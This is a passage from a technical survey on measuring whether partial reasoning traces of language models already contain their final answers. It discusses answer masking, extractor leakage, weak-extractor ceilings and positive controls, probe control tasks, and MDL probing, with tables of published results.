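Small error rates per sentence add up over a trace. Chen and colleagues printed an AIME trace that states its answer seven times. If a detector catches 95 percent of statements and its misses are independent, about 30 percent of such traces will still contain the answer after masking. Even if it catches 99 percent, about 7 percent will. The audit should therefore count traces with at least one missed answer.

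Hand-labelled samples are often too small to rule out such errors. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* validates its detectors on 100 sentences for MATH, 37 for GPQA and 68 for LSAT, a law school admission test. A detector that makes no mistakes on 37 sentences could still have an error rate of up to about 9.5 percent. The sample also has to include sentences the detector did not flag, because flagged ones can reveal only false alarms.

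The most useful traces to read are those where the extractor succeeds after masking but fails with the question alone, because answers that the mask missed will be concentrated in them. Requiring the extractor to copy out the passage that states the answer makes these misses easier to find. If a program confirms that the passage contains the answer, the mask failed to remove it there.

### Why open-ended answers are harder to mask

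An option letter appears in only a few forms, and the wording of the option is known in advance. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, usually written in digits. Other numerical answers can take more forms, such as 1/2, 0.5, 50 percent or "half" for one half. An algebraic expression has endless equivalents, so researchers need a program to test whether two expressions are equal.

Answers in words are even harder to mask. Garcia used 150 commonsense questions with answers such as "the fire grows". If a trace contains a paraphrase such as "the flames spread", a judge should catch it. But the trace might also include the remark that the wind is feeding the fire, which is both a reason for the answer and very nearly the answer itself. Deleting that remark removes reasoning, but keeping it leaves the extractor almost nothing to infer.

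Deleting every mention of the answer may also make the trace unreadable. For example, if a question asks which of two people was born first, both names will appear throughout the reasoning. In that case, researchers can delete just the sentences that choose between the names. Masking removes some types of answer much more thoroughly than others, so researchers should report masked results for numbers, names and phrases separately.

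### A missing answer line and a false one

Garcia's main experiment shows how much the line stating the answer can affect accuracy. The worked solutions to GSM8K problems end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". Garcia corrupted one third of each solution at a time by swapping operators and raising numbers by one. Corrupting the last third cut Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97 to 21 percent, while corrupting the first or middle third did no harm. Because the last third includes the answer, these results alone don't show that the model depended on the last steps of the reasoning.

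Garcia then removed the answer line and repeated the test on 300 problems. Accuracy was 96 percent with the other steps intact and 92 percent with the last third corrupted, a loss of 0.040. The last third had mattered mainly because it contained the answer line, which the corruption had made false. Garcia describes this as a comparison of 300 matched problems, but the published accuracies behind the earlier loss of 0.760 come from 100 problems. The difference between the two losses is much too large for this mismatch to explain.

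This edit corresponds to only the second step of masking. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer, so many of the texts probably still contained it. Corrupting any one third of the stripped solutions lowered the score by at most 6.3 points, so the model didn't depend on any single remaining copy.

In another test, Garcia combined correct and corrupt steps with correct and false answer lines.

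| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B: correct (%) | Qwen 2.5-3B: repeats false line (%) | Qwen3-8B: correct (%) | Qwen3-8B: repeats false line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| Corrupt | Correct | 95 | – | 98.7 | – |
| Correct | False | 40 | 56 | 35.3 | 64.7 |
| Corrupt | False | 2 | 95 | 4.7 | 92.0 |

Garcia's estimate of 1 to 5 points for the effect of the reasoning applies only when the answer line is correct and the model doesn't need the steps. When the answer line is wrong, correct steps raise the smaller model's accuracy from 2 to 40 percent.

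The third row of the table is Garcia's conflicting-answer test. The next table shows the test's results for models of different sizes, each tested on 100 GSM8K problems.

| Model | Correct despite the false line (%) | Repeats the false line (%) | Correct from the question alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 2 | 98 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 41 | 59 | 5–10 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 39 | 30 | 0 |
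| Qwen 2.5-14B | 93 | 6 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 94 | 1 | 30 |

On the 70 problems that the 32-billion-parameter model couldn't answer without a trace, it still answered 92.9 percent correctly and repeated the false line on 1.4 percent, so it must have inferred the correct answers from the steps. As an extractor, it would misreport the answer of a reasoner that works correctly but makes a mistake in its last line.

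Factors other than size also affect how often a model repeats a false answer. With a stronger false statement and a different set of problems, Qwen 2.5-14B repeated the false answer 17.5 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the newer Qwen3-14B. Under similar conditions, Garcia reports a rate of 100 percent for Qwen 2.5-7B, but this counts replies with a stray minus sign as matches. Exact matching gives 30 percent, although the model never gave the correct answer under either rule. Researchers can't predict from a model's size how often it will repeat a stated answer, so they should run this test on the extractor they plan to use.

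### Removing answers from model-written traces

Wang and Wei found that removing answer statements from a trace made little difference to accuracy. They used an automatic detector to delete every sentence that declares an answer, which removed roughly 3 to 11 percent of a trace's words, depending on the dataset. For the pair of models they report, the deletions had no detectable effect on accuracy on MMLU-Pro or MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On LogiQA, accuracy fell by about half a point.

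Wang and Wei also edited individual words in the traces. Deleting the words that a trace shared with the correct option lowered accuracy slightly. Replacing them with words from a random wrong option lowered accuracy more, but the extractor then chose that wrong option only about 6 to 8 percent of the time. They conclude that the extractor does not simply output whichever answer the text makes prominent.

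The swap may not have been a strong test of this. They removed references to options in a separate condition, so a trace with swapped words could presumably still include "the answer is C". The 6 to 8 percent also needs to be compared with how often the extractor picks the same wrong option when the trace is unaltered.

Finally, they cut more and more from the end of each trace, and accuracy fell almost linearly. They argue that a decisive final passage would have caused a sharp drop, so the useful evidence must be spread through the trace.

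That argument works for a single trace but not for an average over many. Suppose every trace has one decisive sentence, and the positions of these sentences are spread evenly from beginning to end across the dataset. Cutting the last tenth of every trace would remove the decisive sentence from a tenth of them, and cutting the last fifth would remove it from a fifth. Average accuracy would fall in a straight line even though accuracy on each trace dropped sharply. Plotting each question separately would show which explanation is right.

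### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Garcia's largest effects come from false answers, whereas Wang and Wei's stripping test only removed answers. An extractor that copies a stated answer may also manage without one. Removing the answer line lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's score by about one point, yet the model repeated a false line in more than half of cases. Removal therefore measures how much an extractor needs the stated answer, whereas a false answer measures how much it uses one. Wang and Wei's result shows that most of the trace's benefit remains without stated answers, but it doesn't show that their extractors ignore them.

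The formats differ too. Garcia's solutions give the answer in a fixed closing line. Wang and Wei used model-written traces, mostly for multiple-choice questions, where the discussion of an option can suggest that it is the answer long before the trace says so. Their extractors could also answer many more of the questions on their own. The first three rows below come from Garcia's experiments and the last from Wang and Wei's.

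| Questions and extractor | Full trace (%) | Answer statement removed (%) | Question only (%) | Lost by removal (points) | Left above question-only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen 2.5-3B | 97 | 96 | 6 | 1 | 90 |
| MATH, DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 69 | 54 | 1 | 15 | 53 |
| Commonsense, Qwen 2.5-3B | 82 | 35 | 9 | 47 | 26 |
| MMLU-Pro, one of the pairs | 84 | about 84 | 58 | about 0 | about 26 |

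A drop in accuracy when the answer is removed from the trace is a sign that the extractor was copying it. If the aim is to find the reasoner's current answer, the extractor should copy, so a large drop is desirable. The drop is only a lower limit on copying, though, because it leaves out every question where the extractor copied the answer but could also have inferred it. If the prompt forbids inference, an extractor that follows it should reply "not yet determined" to nearly every masked trace.

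Success after masking is harder to interpret and has to be compared with the question-only score. The distilled DeepSeek model got 54 percent of the masked MATH problems right and only 1 percent without a trace, so it must have used the remaining text. On MMLU-Pro, the extractor scored 84 percent, only 26 points above its question-only score.

The commonsense questions also leave 26 points, for a different reason. The extractor could answer few of them on its own, but it needed the last line of the trace for more than half of its correct answers. This fits the idea that answers in words are harder to reconstruct from partial reasoning than the result of a sum, though the comparison uses only one set of 150 questions.

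Li and colleagues separate these contributions with two controls, one that keeps only the last line of the trace and one that removes only that line. If an extractor does as well with the last line alone as with the full trace, copying is enough to explain its score.

### The mask as a clue

A visible gap can reveal the answer that was removed. If a trace discusses options A, C and D but has a blank wherever it mentioned B, the blanks identify B as the answer. Similarly, the extractor can infer from "It is either 5 or [removed]" that the answer is not 5. Candidate answers can also reveal the answer without any reasoning, as they did 63 to 78 percent of the time in *VLMs Read Aloud* when no other evidence was given.

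Deleting whole sentences leaves no gap, but the text may no longer make sense. Another option is to replace the answer with a different one. *VLMs Read Aloud* uses wrong answers of the same kind and a similar length, replacing a number with a number and a name with a name. Such a replacement is hard to spot, but the test then measures whether the extractor follows a false answer.

Even a seemingly neutral sentence in place of the answer can affect the model's reply. In one version of the experiment, Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign before its answer in 94 of 100 replies, and its accuracy was 6 percent, below the 10 percent it scored with no trace. With another placeholder, "The calculation above gives the result.", accuracy was 27 percent.

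For Phi-3-mini, this second placeholder gave 90 percent accuracy, compared with 34 percent when the correct answer line was present. Garcia suggests that explicit answer text sometimes overrides the model's reasoning, but that can't explain why a correct line would lower accuracy. The model's reply format seems a likelier cause. Three other placeholders, tested on 500 problems, gave accuracies from 61 to 75 percent, so wording alone can change accuracy by 14 points.

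Researchers should therefore try plain deletion and at least two placeholders. They can also apply a sham mask, which removes the same amount of text from places that do not state the answer. If the sham mask lowers the match rate as much as the real one, the drop comes from the damage to the text. Wang and Wei randomly masked 30 or 50 percent of concept words, which is a rough version of this check.

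### Answers that the reasoner later rejects

Long traces often contain more than one candidate answer. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, the judges labelled 5 percent of early steps, 14 percent of middle steps and 13 percent of late steps as backtracking. For example, a trace might read, "Seven boxes hold 74 pencils, so 5 are left. Wait, 7 times 12 is 84. So 15 are left." If researchers mask only the final answer, the 5 remains. An extractor that copies the 5 will count as a failure, and the drop in accuracy will look like evidence that it can't infer the answer.

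The right mask also depends on where the trace is cut. If the partial trace ends just before "Wait", the current answer is 5, and a mask that targets the final answer, 15, removes nothing. The mask should instead cover the last candidate that the reasoner hasn't rejected by the cut. The first appearance of 15 doesn't always show when the reasoner settled on it, because it may have guessed 15, dropped it and come back to it.

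A judge can list every candidate answer in order and note whether it was still the reasoner's answer where the trace was cut. Researchers can then compare masking only the current answer with masking all the candidates in the same way, so that no gap stands out. In both versions, they should record whether the extractor reports the current answer, a rejected candidate, the answer it gives from the question alone, or "not yet determined".

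Early candidate answers may have little effect on some extractors. When Garcia moved the false answer from the last line to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B repeated it 2 percent of the time, down from 59 percent, even though the solution no longer ended with an answer line. A rejected answer just before the cut could have a much larger effect, because it may be the last answer left in the text once its replacement is masked.

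## Extractors too weak to solve the task

Shuffling, swapping and masking change what the extractor reads. Researchers can also change the extractor, by choosing one that can't answer the question on its own. If a model fails a question even when it may reason at length, but reports the reasoner's answer after seeing a partial trace, it must have reached that answer with the trace's help. This control therefore shows that the extractor didn't solve the problem alone, but not whether the trace stated the answer or only contained enough partial work for the extractor to finish.

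A low question-only score under a tight token limit doesn't show that an extractor is too weak to solve the task. Some extractors solve far more problems when they can write before answering, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did in Chen and colleagues' AIME test, and some keep reasoning after the trace is cut off, as Koh and colleagues found. In either case, the extractor's question-only score with a full reasoning budget is an upper limit on what it could have supplied itself.

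### Qualifying an extractor

An extractor has to pass two tests on the questions that the study will use. The first measures how well it can solve those questions at its best. Researchers give it each question without the trace, turn its reasoning mode on, and allow it at least as many tokens as the reasoner had. They sample it repeatedly and count how often it matches the reasoner's final answer, correct or not. If it never matches in 50 attempts at a question, its true match rate on that question is probably below about 7 percent. Researchers also need to check for replies that run out of tokens or use the wrong format, because these make the extractor look weaker than it is.

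Lucky guesses should count as matches, because an extractor that can guess an answer without the trace can also guess it with the trace. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition problem on which Qwen3-0.6B made no progress through almost its whole trace, then gave the correct answer, 80, while writing that its reasoning didn't support it. The paper has a different concern about such guesses. It treats them as a flaw in scores that credit a model if any of several attempts is right, since those scores are supposed to measure ability.

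This control works better with open-ended questions than with multiple choice. In multiple choice, the ceiling should be close to chance rather than zero, and no single question can be shown to be too hard for the extractor.

In the second test, the positive control, the extractor reads complete traces that state the reasoner's final answer, with the same prompt and token limit as in the main measurement. Some of these traces should end in wrong answers. A reasonable requirement is that the extractor's answer matches the reasoner's on 95 percent of the traces. If the extractor fails this test, its low scores on partial traces are not evidence of what those traces contain.

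Suppose an extractor gives the same answer as the reasoner on 3 percent of questions when it sees only the question, 97 percent when it also sees the complete trace, and 40 percent when it sees half of the trace. The extractor's ability to solve the questions itself can account for only about 3 of those 40 percentage points.

### Three reasoners and four weaker extractors

Cheng and colleagues ran the most useful published test of weak extractors. They paired each of three reasoners with each of four weaker extractors, making twelve pairs. The table shows how often each model solved the tasks with its own full reasoning.

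| Model | Role | AIME (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | ZebraLogic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Reasoner | 84.44 | 81.22 | 96.04 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reasoner | 76.67 | 83.17 | 79.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoner | 70.00 | 75.61 | 90.21 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Extractor | 45.56 | 63.17 | 61.88 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Extractor | 40.00 | 63.41 | 10.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | Extractor | 36.67 | 61.95 | 24.58 |
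| Qwen3-0.6B | Extractor | 15.56 | 40.73 | 8.12 |

The ten segments of each trace were roughly equal in length and ended at sentence boundaries. For forced answering, Cheng and colleagues asked for the final answer "based on the reasoning so far" and took a majority vote over five replies. For free continuation, they sampled five continuations from the same cut and took one answer from each.

When given complete traces, the extractors were nearly as accurate as the reasoners. The accuracy gap, averaged over all pairs and both ways of answering, was 0.17 points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, where badly formatted answers caused some of the gap. Qwen3-0.6B, which solves about 16 percent of AIME problems on its own, can therefore read a finished AIME trace well enough to score about as high as the model that wrote it.

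This is a good but imperfect positive control, because Cheng and colleagues compared accuracies, not how often each extractor gave the reasoner's own answer. Each of the 90 AIME problems is worth 1.1 points, so an average gap of 0.17 points probably reflects small differences in both directions that cancel out.

None of the four extractors passes a strict ceiling test on AIME as a whole, since even Qwen3-0.6B solves 14 of the 90 problems. Qwen3-0.6B could pass on many of the other 76 if repeated attempts confirmed that it can't solve them.

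### Which tasks allow a clean reading

The extractors had very different abilities but read identical text. If their own solving contributed much to their scores, the better solvers should have scored higher. They didn't on AIME with forced answering, where the four curves nearly coincide along the whole trace.

The timing of the first correct answers supports the same conclusion. The next table covers only cases where the reasoner was right and the extractor was right at one or more cuts.

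| First correct answer came before the trace stated the complete answer | AIME (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | ZebraLogic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answering | 5.5 | 64.4 | 40.1 |
| Free continuation | 88.1 | – | 77.1 |

Forced answering on AIME gives the clearest result of the three tasks. The extractors almost never succeed until the trace states an answer they can copy. The 5.5 percent figure may be slightly too low, because a search for the correct integer can match an intermediate result and place the stated answer too early in the trace.

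Even without a trace, the extractors' scores on MMLU-Pro differ, and the weakest extractor solves 41 percent of the ten-option questions, about four times the rate of random guessing. An early match could therefore easily be the extractor's own answer. A cleaner test would need a much weaker model or harder questions.

ZebraLogic cleanly tests whether an extractor solves the problem itself, at least with Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM3-3B, which solve only 8 and 10 percent of the puzzles on their own. With forced answering, all four extractors start low, and their curves separate only once the trace contains useful information. The better extractors seem to infer more from the same partial solution. A match on ZebraLogic is therefore good evidence that the extractor used the trace, but weaker evidence that the reasoner had already finished the puzzle.

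The ZebraLogic results also show why researchers need to measure ability separately for each task. Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B score almost the same on MMLU-Pro and within six points of each other on AIME, but Qwen3-1.7B solves six times as many ZebraLogic puzzles. A researcher who picked SmolLM3-3B as a weak extractor because of its ZebraLogic score would be using the strongest of the four on MMLU-Pro. Parameter count is not a reliable guide either, since the largest extractor, with 8 billion parameters, comes third on AIME and MMLU-Pro.

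### When partial work makes a hard question easy

A question that is out of reach at the start of a trace may be easy by the middle of it. Bachmann and colleagues illustrate this with a 1989 competition problem, which asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. It looks laborious without a calculator. But for any whole number *n*,

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)².

With *n* = 28, the answer is 28² + 3 × 28 + 1, or 869. Once a trace supplies the identity, an extractor that could never have found it may be able to do this arithmetic, even if the reasoner hasn't yet substituted 28 for *n*.

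They also measured the effect by giving Qwen3-0.6B the beginnings of two stronger models' traces on the 2025 AIME problems to continue. Its accuracy rose markedly with as little as 20 percent of the trace, and it solved some problems it had previously failed. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B also helped, but less than those from a larger Qwen model.

Cheng and colleagues collected 494 AIME cases in which an extractor failed without the trace but succeeded by freely continuing the beginning of a trace that had not yet stated the answer. A language model classified 235 of these beginnings as mainly setting up an approach, 234 as containing concrete intermediate results and 25 as mixed or unclear. The labels are rough, since a manual check agreed with 42 of 50.

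One of the beginnings that only set up an approach is from a problem about a game in which players remove one or four tokens at a time. The task is to count the starting positions from which the second player can force a win. The reasoner had defined a losing position and stated the rule for finding more, but it hadn't started counting. The distilled Llama model continued from there and reached the correct count. This shows that the rule was useful, but the reasoner can't have had the count as its current answer yet, at least not from anything it had written.

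The trace may have contributed little in some of the 494 cases. An extractor counted as failing without a trace if a vote over five attempts was wrong, and it then got new attempts at every cut. Suppose the partial traces were useless and the extractor had a constant 30 percent chance of being right on each attempt. Its chance of getting at least three of five attempts right would be 16 percent at any one cut, but 80 percent at one or more of nine cuts. The same problem affects the 88.1 percent figure for free continuation. Researchers can avoid it by measuring the ceiling with many more attempts and by comparing whole curves instead of first successes.

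An extractor too weak to solve the task alone may still be able to finish the reasoner's partial work, and this gets easier as the trace goes on. Finishing that work isn't extractor leakage, but a study of the reasoner's current answer also needs to limit the weak extractor to a few tokens.

### What weak extractors miss

An extractor too weak to solve the problem may also be too weak to follow the trace. In the pencil problem, a trace might end, "So she has one full box and three loose ones." The reasoner has effectively settled on 15, but an extractor that looks only for a stated total could return 3 or no answer.

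Complete traces won't reveal this weakness, because they usually state the answer plainly. The positive control should therefore also include harder traces, some that give the answer only in other words and some that stop one easy step before it. Bachmann and colleagues found that small models can fail at such a step. In a problem about a walk with a stop at a coffee shop, a small Qwen2.5 model reliably set up the equations and found the walking speed, but it often went wrong when it only had to substitute the speed and find the length of the stop.

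*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* gives the broadest evidence on what weak models can follow, covering about 84,000 traces from 12 reasoners on MATH, GPQA and LSAT questions. Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, received increasingly long beginnings of correct traces and could write up to 1,024 tokens before answering. The study also asked weak models to judge whether complete traces were correct, after another model had inserted errors into some of them. Each judging score below is the mean of the success rates on correct and incorrect traces, so guessing gives 50 percent.

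| Weak model | Solves MATH alone (%) | Judges MATH traces (%) | Solves GPQA alone (%) | Judges GPQA traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 21.4 | 86.5 | 27.0 | 56.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21.4 | 85.2 | 33.0 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.5 | 40.0 | 25.3 | 52.2 |

The three models score almost the same on MATH when working alone, but two of them judge MATH traces well and the third does worse than guessing. A low solo score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can read a trace, so the positive control has to be a separate test.

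On GPQA, none of the three models is much better than chance at judging answers. The study suggests that a reader can check arithmetic from the text but must already know the science to check a scientific claim. But reporting an answer is easier than judging one. Phi-3-Mini averaged 57.0 percent on GPQA across the partial traces, compared with 27.0 percent with no trace, so it could use the traces even though it couldn't check them.

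The solo MATH scores look too low. Models with 1, 3.8 and 7 billion parameters scored within a point of one another, which seems implausible on competition mathematics. The prompt included instructions both to reason step by step and to reply with only the final answer, which may have led the models to skip the reasoning. If so, these scores aren't upper limits on what the models can solve alone, and some of the apparent benefit of the traces could be leakage from models that started to reason once they had a trace as an example.

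Some reasoners' traces also help weak extractors more than others do. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 reasoners, but its traces ranked eleventh for how much they helped the weak models. Its MATH traces averaged 581 tokens, compared with 4,471 for OpenReasoning-32B, whose traces ranked second. If a weak extractor finds the answer later in a terse trace, the reasoner may have skipped steps that the extractor needed, so the delay doesn't show that the reasoner settled on its answer later.

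Kimi-K2-Thinking, the best-ranked reasoner overall, got much of its MATH score from answers stated in its partial traces. When the study excluded partial traces with a detected answer, the weak models' average accuracy fell from 60.0 to 43.1 percent on Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces but stayed at about 58 percent on OpenReasoning-32B's. The detector found only about three quarters of the answers in a hand-labelled sample, so the weak models may still have copied some answers from the remaining traces.

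The weak models did much worse with traces that ended in a wrong answer. Phi-3-Mini reached the correct answer 18.5 percent of the time on wrong MATH traces and 53.0 percent on correct ones. A model that ignored the traces would show a smaller gap, but the wrong traces probably came from harder problems, which could explain part of the difference. The study didn't report how often the weak models gave the trace's wrong answer, which would have directly tested whether they read the traces.

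### When weak extractors agree

Agreement among several weak extractors does not prove that they found the answer in the trace. Cheng and colleagues tested agreement for a related purpose, deciding when the reasoner can stop. Their simpler rule stopped at the first cut where all the extractors gave the same answer. A stricter rule required the same agreed answer at two consecutive cuts. The table shows the results for all four extractors with forced answering.

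| Task and rule | Share of the trace used (%) | Accuracy relative to the reasoner (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, one cut | 67.8 | −11.9 |
| AIME, two cuts | 81.6 | +1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, one cut | 52.0 | −7.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, two cuts | 67.3 | −2.8 |
| ZebraLogic, one cut | 85.6 | −3.8 |
| ZebraLogic, two cuts | 93.9 | −0.6 |

On AIME, in a third of the cases where the extractors agreed at a single cut, the trace had not yet stated the correct answer. These extractors could not solve the problem in a short reply, so they may all have copied the same intermediate result. Requiring them to agree at two cuts in a row reduced the share to 8 percent. With only two extractors on MMLU-Pro, the single-cut rule stopped after 30 percent of the trace and lowered accuracy by 23.7 points.

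Extractors can also agree because they make the same mistakes even when given no trace. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time on the four-option questions, but actual agreement was substantially higher. It was higher still for models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. Two Llama models agreed 97 percent of the time when both were wrong, which is consistent with one being based on the other.

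More accurate models tended to share more errors, which is a reason to use a weak extractor, preferably one with a different base model from the reasoner.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to measure this risk. Each model answers each question five times, which gives 25 pairings of one model's answers with the other's. The score is the number of pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose a reasoner answers the pencil problem with 5 four times and 15 once, and an extractor without the trace answers 5 twice, 15 once and 84 twice. Both answer 5 in 4 × 2 = 8 pairings. Both give the correct answer, 15, in one pairing, so at least one is wrong in the other 24. The score is 8 divided by 24, or 33 percent. With a score that high, an extracted answer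 of 5 would be weak evidence that the extractor had read the trace.

When nearly all models choose the same "wrong" answer, it can also mean that the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models missed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

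### A ladder of extractors

If a single weak extractor has a low match rate, the partial traces may not contain the answers, or the extractor may be too weak to extract them. Researchers can find out which by giving the same traces to several extractors of increasing strength, with the same prompt and token limit. The invented results below are for 200 open-ended questions, scored against the reasoner's final answer.

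| Extractor | Question alone, full reasoning (%) | Complete trace (%) | First half of the trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 62 | 21 |
| B | 3 | 97 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 98 | 42 |
| D | 75 | 99 | 71 |

Extractor A fails the positive control, so its 21 percent score is little evidence about the traces. B can read traces but can barely solve anything itself, so its 40 percent is the most trustworthy figure in the table. C solves ten times as many questions as B but scores only two points higher on the half traces. This small gain suggests that the token limit is preventing C from solving the questions itself and that any competent reader could find the answer in about 40 percent of the half traces. The AIME curves in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues are similarly flat.

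D may score higher than C because it solves the questions itself or because it is better at inferring an answer from partial work. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can compare D's and B's scores on the 50 questions that D can't solve alone. If the scores are about equal, D's advantage comes from questions it can solve, and leakage is the likely explanation. If D is still far ahead, it is probably inferring more from the text.

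If the extractors' curves are already in order of ability with no trace, as on MMLU-Pro, differences at early cuts come mostly from leakage. If the curves start together and separate later, as on ZebraLogic, the extractors differ in how well they use the trace.

The strongest extractors may also match the reasoner's final answer less often than a weaker model does, because they correct the reasoner's mistakes. Garcia's 32-billion-parameter model did this when it rejected false answer lines.

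*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* includes something close to a ladder of extractors. With partial traces from different reasoners, average accuracy on 151 MATH problems ranged from 49 to 75 percent for Phi-3-Mini, 62 to 85 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, and 71 to 96 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. It is surprising that Qwen2.5-14B did better than Llama-3.3-70B, because it scored about 48 points lower when solving the problems alone. The restrictive prompt probably lowered its solo score, though it may instead be very good at extracting answers from traces while solving few problems itself, which would make it an ideal extractor. It would need a proper ceiling test before anyone relied on it.

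The reasoners ranked in much the same order whichever model read their traces, so a study that only compares reasoners may not need many extractors of different strengths. A study that reports how early a reasoner settles on an answer does need them, because the level of the curve depends heavily on the extractor.

The extractors on the ladder should preferably come from different families, and at least one should be unrelated to the reasoner. In the same study, replacing Phi-3-Mini with Qwen2.5-14B raised MATH accuracy by 33 points on traces from reasoners built on Qwen models and by 24 points on the others. If every extractor is related to the reasoner, accuracy could therefore rise along the ladder because the writing in the traces resembles the extractors' own, even if the extractors are no better at reading traces in general.

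## Controls for trained extractors and for readers of internal activations

The extractors described so far are models that researchers prompt but don't train. Researchers can instead train an extractor on pairs of partial traces and answers, or train a probe on the reasoner's internal activations, as in *Reasoning Theater*. Training usually raises the match rate, but it also gives the extractor new ways to succeed without reading.

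Suppose researchers cut the traces of 1,000 questions at ten points each, which gives 10,000 pairs. An extractor trained on these pairs can learn that 12 is a common answer, that "What percentage" questions usually yield numbers below 100, or that traces longer than 500 words have usually settled on an answer. If the researchers set aside a random fifth of the pairs for testing, almost every test question will also appear in training at another cut, so the extractor can remember its answer. An untrained question-only reader has learned neither the patterns nor the answers, so it gives too low a baseline.

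### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in probes of ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in a sentence as a vector. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from its vector. A successful probe may have found the part of speech there, or it may only have recognised the word and remembered its usual tag. Their test for memorising has four steps:

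1. Give every distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in roughly the proportions in which the real tags occur.
2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels, using the same vectors.
4. Test both probes on new sentences and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

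The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. It can't do this for words missing from the training data, which limits its score on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
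| One hidden layer, far fewer units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags but 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that the vectors represent grammar. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training to discourage memorising, didn't help. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real tags.

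For a trained text extractor, questions take the place of words, and the cuts for each question take the place of a word's occurrences. Researchers can assign each question the answer to another question, use that answer at every cut, and train a copy of the extractor on these shuffled pairings. If the copy gives the same false answers at cuts left out of its training, it can recognise questions and memorise their answers. In that case, the main measurement has to hold out whole questions, including all their runs and cuts.

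Researchers can also test the same copy on the held-out questions, scoring it against the real targets. Any matches should come mostly from giving common answers. If researchers shuffle answers only among questions of the same type, the copy can also learn which answers are common for each type.

However, a language model can often read traces and solve problems before this training begins, and shuffled pairings don't teach it either skill. If a copy trained on them scores near zero, guessing common answers doesn't explain the real extractor's success, but extractor leakage still might.

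### Whether control accuracy measures the probe alone

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) challenged the assumption that a probe's accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe's own capacity. They trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that makes GPT-2 output the tag, without a separate probe. They compared this prefix with two ordinary probes, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with randomly reset weights.

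| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Real tags, reset GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, reset GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points on the trained model. But it also learned the least from the reset model, where it barely beat the 12.6 percent accuracy of always choosing the most common tag. Resetting GPT-2 lowered accuracy on random tags for all three methods, and by far the most for the prefix, so this accuracy does not depend only on the probe.

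The objection is correct, but Hewitt and Liang had partly anticipated it. They noted that a probe must first identify the word from its vector, and used this to compare ELMo's layers. A linear probe on the first layer was 0.6 points more accurate on real tags than one on the second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower. They suggested that the first layer's probe was more accurate because that layer makes words easier to identify, not because it represents grammar better.

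The reset model is also an imperfect test of the prefix. A prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, so resetting those layers disables the method as well as removing the information the prefix was meant to find. Li, Cotterell and Sachan offer a similar explanation and call for further study.

Selectivity is safest for comparing extractors that read the same material. Long traces full of distinctive names may be easier to memorise than short arithmetic ones, so a difference in selectivity between two reasoners could come from how their traces are written.

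### Counting the examples an extractor needs

Final accuracy doesn't show how much training a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead count the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. In the version that is easier to run, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without any compression. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total length is

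L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1).

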